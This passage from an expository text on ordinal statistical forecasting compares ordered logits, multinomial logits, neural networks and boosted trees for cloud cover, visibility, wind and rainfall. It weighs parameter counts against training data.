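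Five years contain about 1,826 days, so by the rule from the last section, the 41 extra parameters would worsen the log score by 0.011 per forecast if they were useless. The study also included seasonal training, with one model for April to September and another for the rest of the year. Each model then has half the data, so the score would worsen by twice as much, 0.022.

Hemri and colleagues introduced the ordered and nominal logits for cloud cover in 2016. Of the methods they studied, the ordered logit with seasonal training had the best forecast skill, according to *Machine learning for total cloud cover prediction*. This later study used the same data and predictors and added a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest.

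Up to seven days ahead, the seasonal ordered logit had the best continuous RPS, the version that weights each cutpoint by the gap between categories. At longer range, the seasonal neural network was best. On the log score, the network caught up with the ordered logit only at day ten. The seasonal multinomial logit had the worst log score of the leading methods at every range. The random forest was further behind, outside the leading group.

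Seasonal training generally improved the continuous RPS, presumably because the link between forecasts and clouds changes over the year. But the multinomial logit had a worse log score with seasonal training than with data from the whole year, possibly because it has more parameters to estimate. By the parameter rule, halving the data raises the expected penalty for estimating its 56 parameters from 0.015 to 0.031, while the penalty for the ordered logit's 15 rises only from 0.004 to 0.008. The ordered logit could therefore use only the more relevant half of the data with little added penalty.

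The differences within the leading group were small, though often statistically significant at individual stations. The multinomial logit was also at a slight disadvantage because it did not include the seventh predictor. That predictor shows how the ordered model can handle a variable whose effect does not go in one direction.

When the 52 forecasts disagree, both a clear and an overcast sky may become less certain. A shared slope on the variance cannot express this, because it would move every forecast in the same direction. The study therefore included the interaction

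s² × sign(d) × d²

where s² is the variance and d is how far the three main cloud forecasts lie, on average, above one half. With a variance of 0.1, the term is 0.009 when d is 0.3 and −0.009 when d is −0.3. A negative slope on it pulls cloudy forecasts down and clear ones up, so that disagreement moves both towards the middle. One well-chosen term replaced much of the freedom for which the multinomial logit needs separate slopes.

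The study also raised very small probabilities to a minimum before computing the log score. It set the minimum so that an event with that probability would have a 1% chance of occurring at least once in the training period. For five years of data, the minimum is about 5.5 in a million, which gives a log score of 12.1 if the event occurs. Without this minimum, a single unexpected outcome could decide a comparison, particularly for a model with many parameters and a few rare categories.

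Adding predictors widens the gap in parameter count between the ordered and multinomial logits. In a second test, at 2,239 stations, the study added the average rainfall forecast to the ordered logit, the neural network and the boosted trees. This added one parameter to the ordered logit, compared with the eight it would have added to the multinomial logit. The ordered logit improved most one day ahead. The neural network improved more at longer range, where it gave the best forecasts.

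### Visibility in 84 categories

Weather stations report visibility in steps of 100 metres up to 5 kilometres, then 1 kilometre, and finally 5 kilometres, which makes 84 possible values. In *Statistical post-processing of visibility ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Lakatos compared an ordered logit with a neural network on this outcome. They left out the multinomial logit because it would need an extremely large amount of training data.

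With seven predictors, for instance, a multinomial logit would have 83 × 8 = 664 parameters and an ordered logit 90. Baran and Lakatos fitted their models to the latest 350 days, so at a single station the multinomial logit would have almost twice as many parameters as cases. Pooling the 30 stations in one of their datasets gives 10,500 cases, but that is only 18 for each of the multinomial logit's 574 extra parameters. Many of the 84 values are also bound to be rare, which is a particular problem for the multinomial logit.

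The ordered logit generally did better than the neural network in two datasets, one from 30 stations in Germany, the Czech Republic and Poland and the other from 42 stations in Germany and France. This supports using the order when there are many categories, but it does not show how badly a multinomial logit would have done.

### Wind and rain

When the categories are ranges of a measurement, a model can use the sizes of the ranges as well as their order. *Extending Extended Logistic Regression for Ensemble Post-Processing* (2013) tested whether this helps. Messner, Mayr and colleagues forecast wind speed and daily rainfall in Paris and Vienna one, two and four days ahead, using about 1,000 days of data. They divided each outcome at its deciles, the nine values that split past observations into ten equal groups. Several rainfall deciles were zero, so they merged those.

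Their models form a scale from least to most structure. For wind speed, the parameter counts are:

| Model | Cutpoints | Slopes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate binary logits | Free | Different at each cutpoint | 27 |
| Ordered logit | Free but in order | Shared | 11 |
| Extended logit | Proportional to the square root of the threshold, plus a constant | Shared | 4 |

Many weather forecasters had previously used the separate binary logits, which are not a multinomial logit and whose lines can cross. Unlike these, the extended logit can give a probability for any wind speed, including those between the nine thresholds.

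Messner and colleagues found, using ten-fold cross-validation and the RPS, that the ordered logit forecast the categories about as well as the extended logit. The ordered logit's freely estimated cutpoints lay close to the square-root curve that the extended logit assumes. Including the distances between categories as well as their order therefore added little, at least with ten categories and 1,000 days. A censored regression fitted to the exact measurements did better for forecasts of the full range of wind speeds or rainfall amounts. Modelling the measurement itself is therefore worth considering when users want more than a few fixed categories.

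Messner and colleagues also found that including the disagreement among the computer forecasts improved every model. In their ordered logit, disagreement changes the spread of the hidden quantity, as in the location-scale model described earlier. This is simpler than the interaction in the cloud study. It takes one parameter and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty in either direction.

### What the machine-learning results add

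Like the multinomial logit, the neural network in the cloud study treated the nine levels of cloud as unordered labels. It had seven inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 15 units, and nine outputs, for a total of 389 weights. It forecast better than the multinomial logit, which had 56 parameters, although the difference in parameter count alone would suggest much worse forecasts from the network. At long range, it also beat the ordered logit.

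The likely explanation is that the network's training limited its effective flexibility. *Machine learning for total cloud cover prediction* penalised large weights and stopped training when forecasts of held-out days no longer improved. The paper describes no such penalty for the multinomial logit. A penalised multinomial logit might have closed some of the gap, so the results are evidence only against an unpenalised nominal model with 56 parameters.

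The results for boosted trees support the same conclusion. These models also ignored the order, using a separate set of trees for each level of cloud. Selecting tree depth by forecast performance gave the simplest possible trees, with a single split on one predictor, in about 86.5% of cases. A sum of such trees cannot represent interactions between predictors. More complicated patterns evidently improved the forecasts little at most stations.

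None of these comparisons isolates the value of using the order. When an ordered logit beats a nominal neural network, as it did for visibility, the reason may be its use of the order, its simpler relationship with the predictors or the way the network was trained. A clean test would train the same network twice, once with nine unordered outputs and once with a single score and eight cutpoints, with everything else unchanged. It should compare log scores as well as the RPS, because both output layers can be trained to maximise the same likelihood.

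### Categories, data and direction

The cases with a direct comparison between an ordered model and a multinomial logit can be set beside the coronary data from the last section:

| Outcome | Categories | Training cases | Extra parameters in the nominal model | Cases per extra parameter | Better forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club football, with Elo | 3 | 794 to 1,032 | 5 | 159 to 206 | Almost equal |
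| Cloud cover, seasonal training | 9 | about 913 | 41 | 22 | Ordered |
| Coronary disease | 5 | 4,888 | 33 | 148 | Nominal, judged by calibration |

Each predictor adds one more parameter to the nominal model than to the ordered model for football, seven more for cloud cover and 82 more for visibility. Even a large dataset can have few observations for each of these extra parameters. The cloud study had millions of forecasts in total, but it fitted each station separately, so each seasonal model had only about 22 days of data per extra parameter.

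Football and coronary disease have similar amounts of data per parameter, so that ratio cannot explain the contrast between them, but the predictors can. A multinomial logit fitted to thousands of football matches found nearly even steps between the results, so the nominal model had little to correct. In the coronary data, age clearly violates the shared-slope assumption.

Cloud cover falls between these two cases. The main predictors are themselves forecasts of cloud, so they act in one direction almost by design, but the disagreement among them does not. The ordered model did well with an extra term for that disagreement. Forecasts that start from another forecast, a rating or a market price will often resemble this case, because someone has already condensed the evidence into a number that runs from low to high. Raw characteristics such as age, symptoms or playing style may not act in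 one direction.
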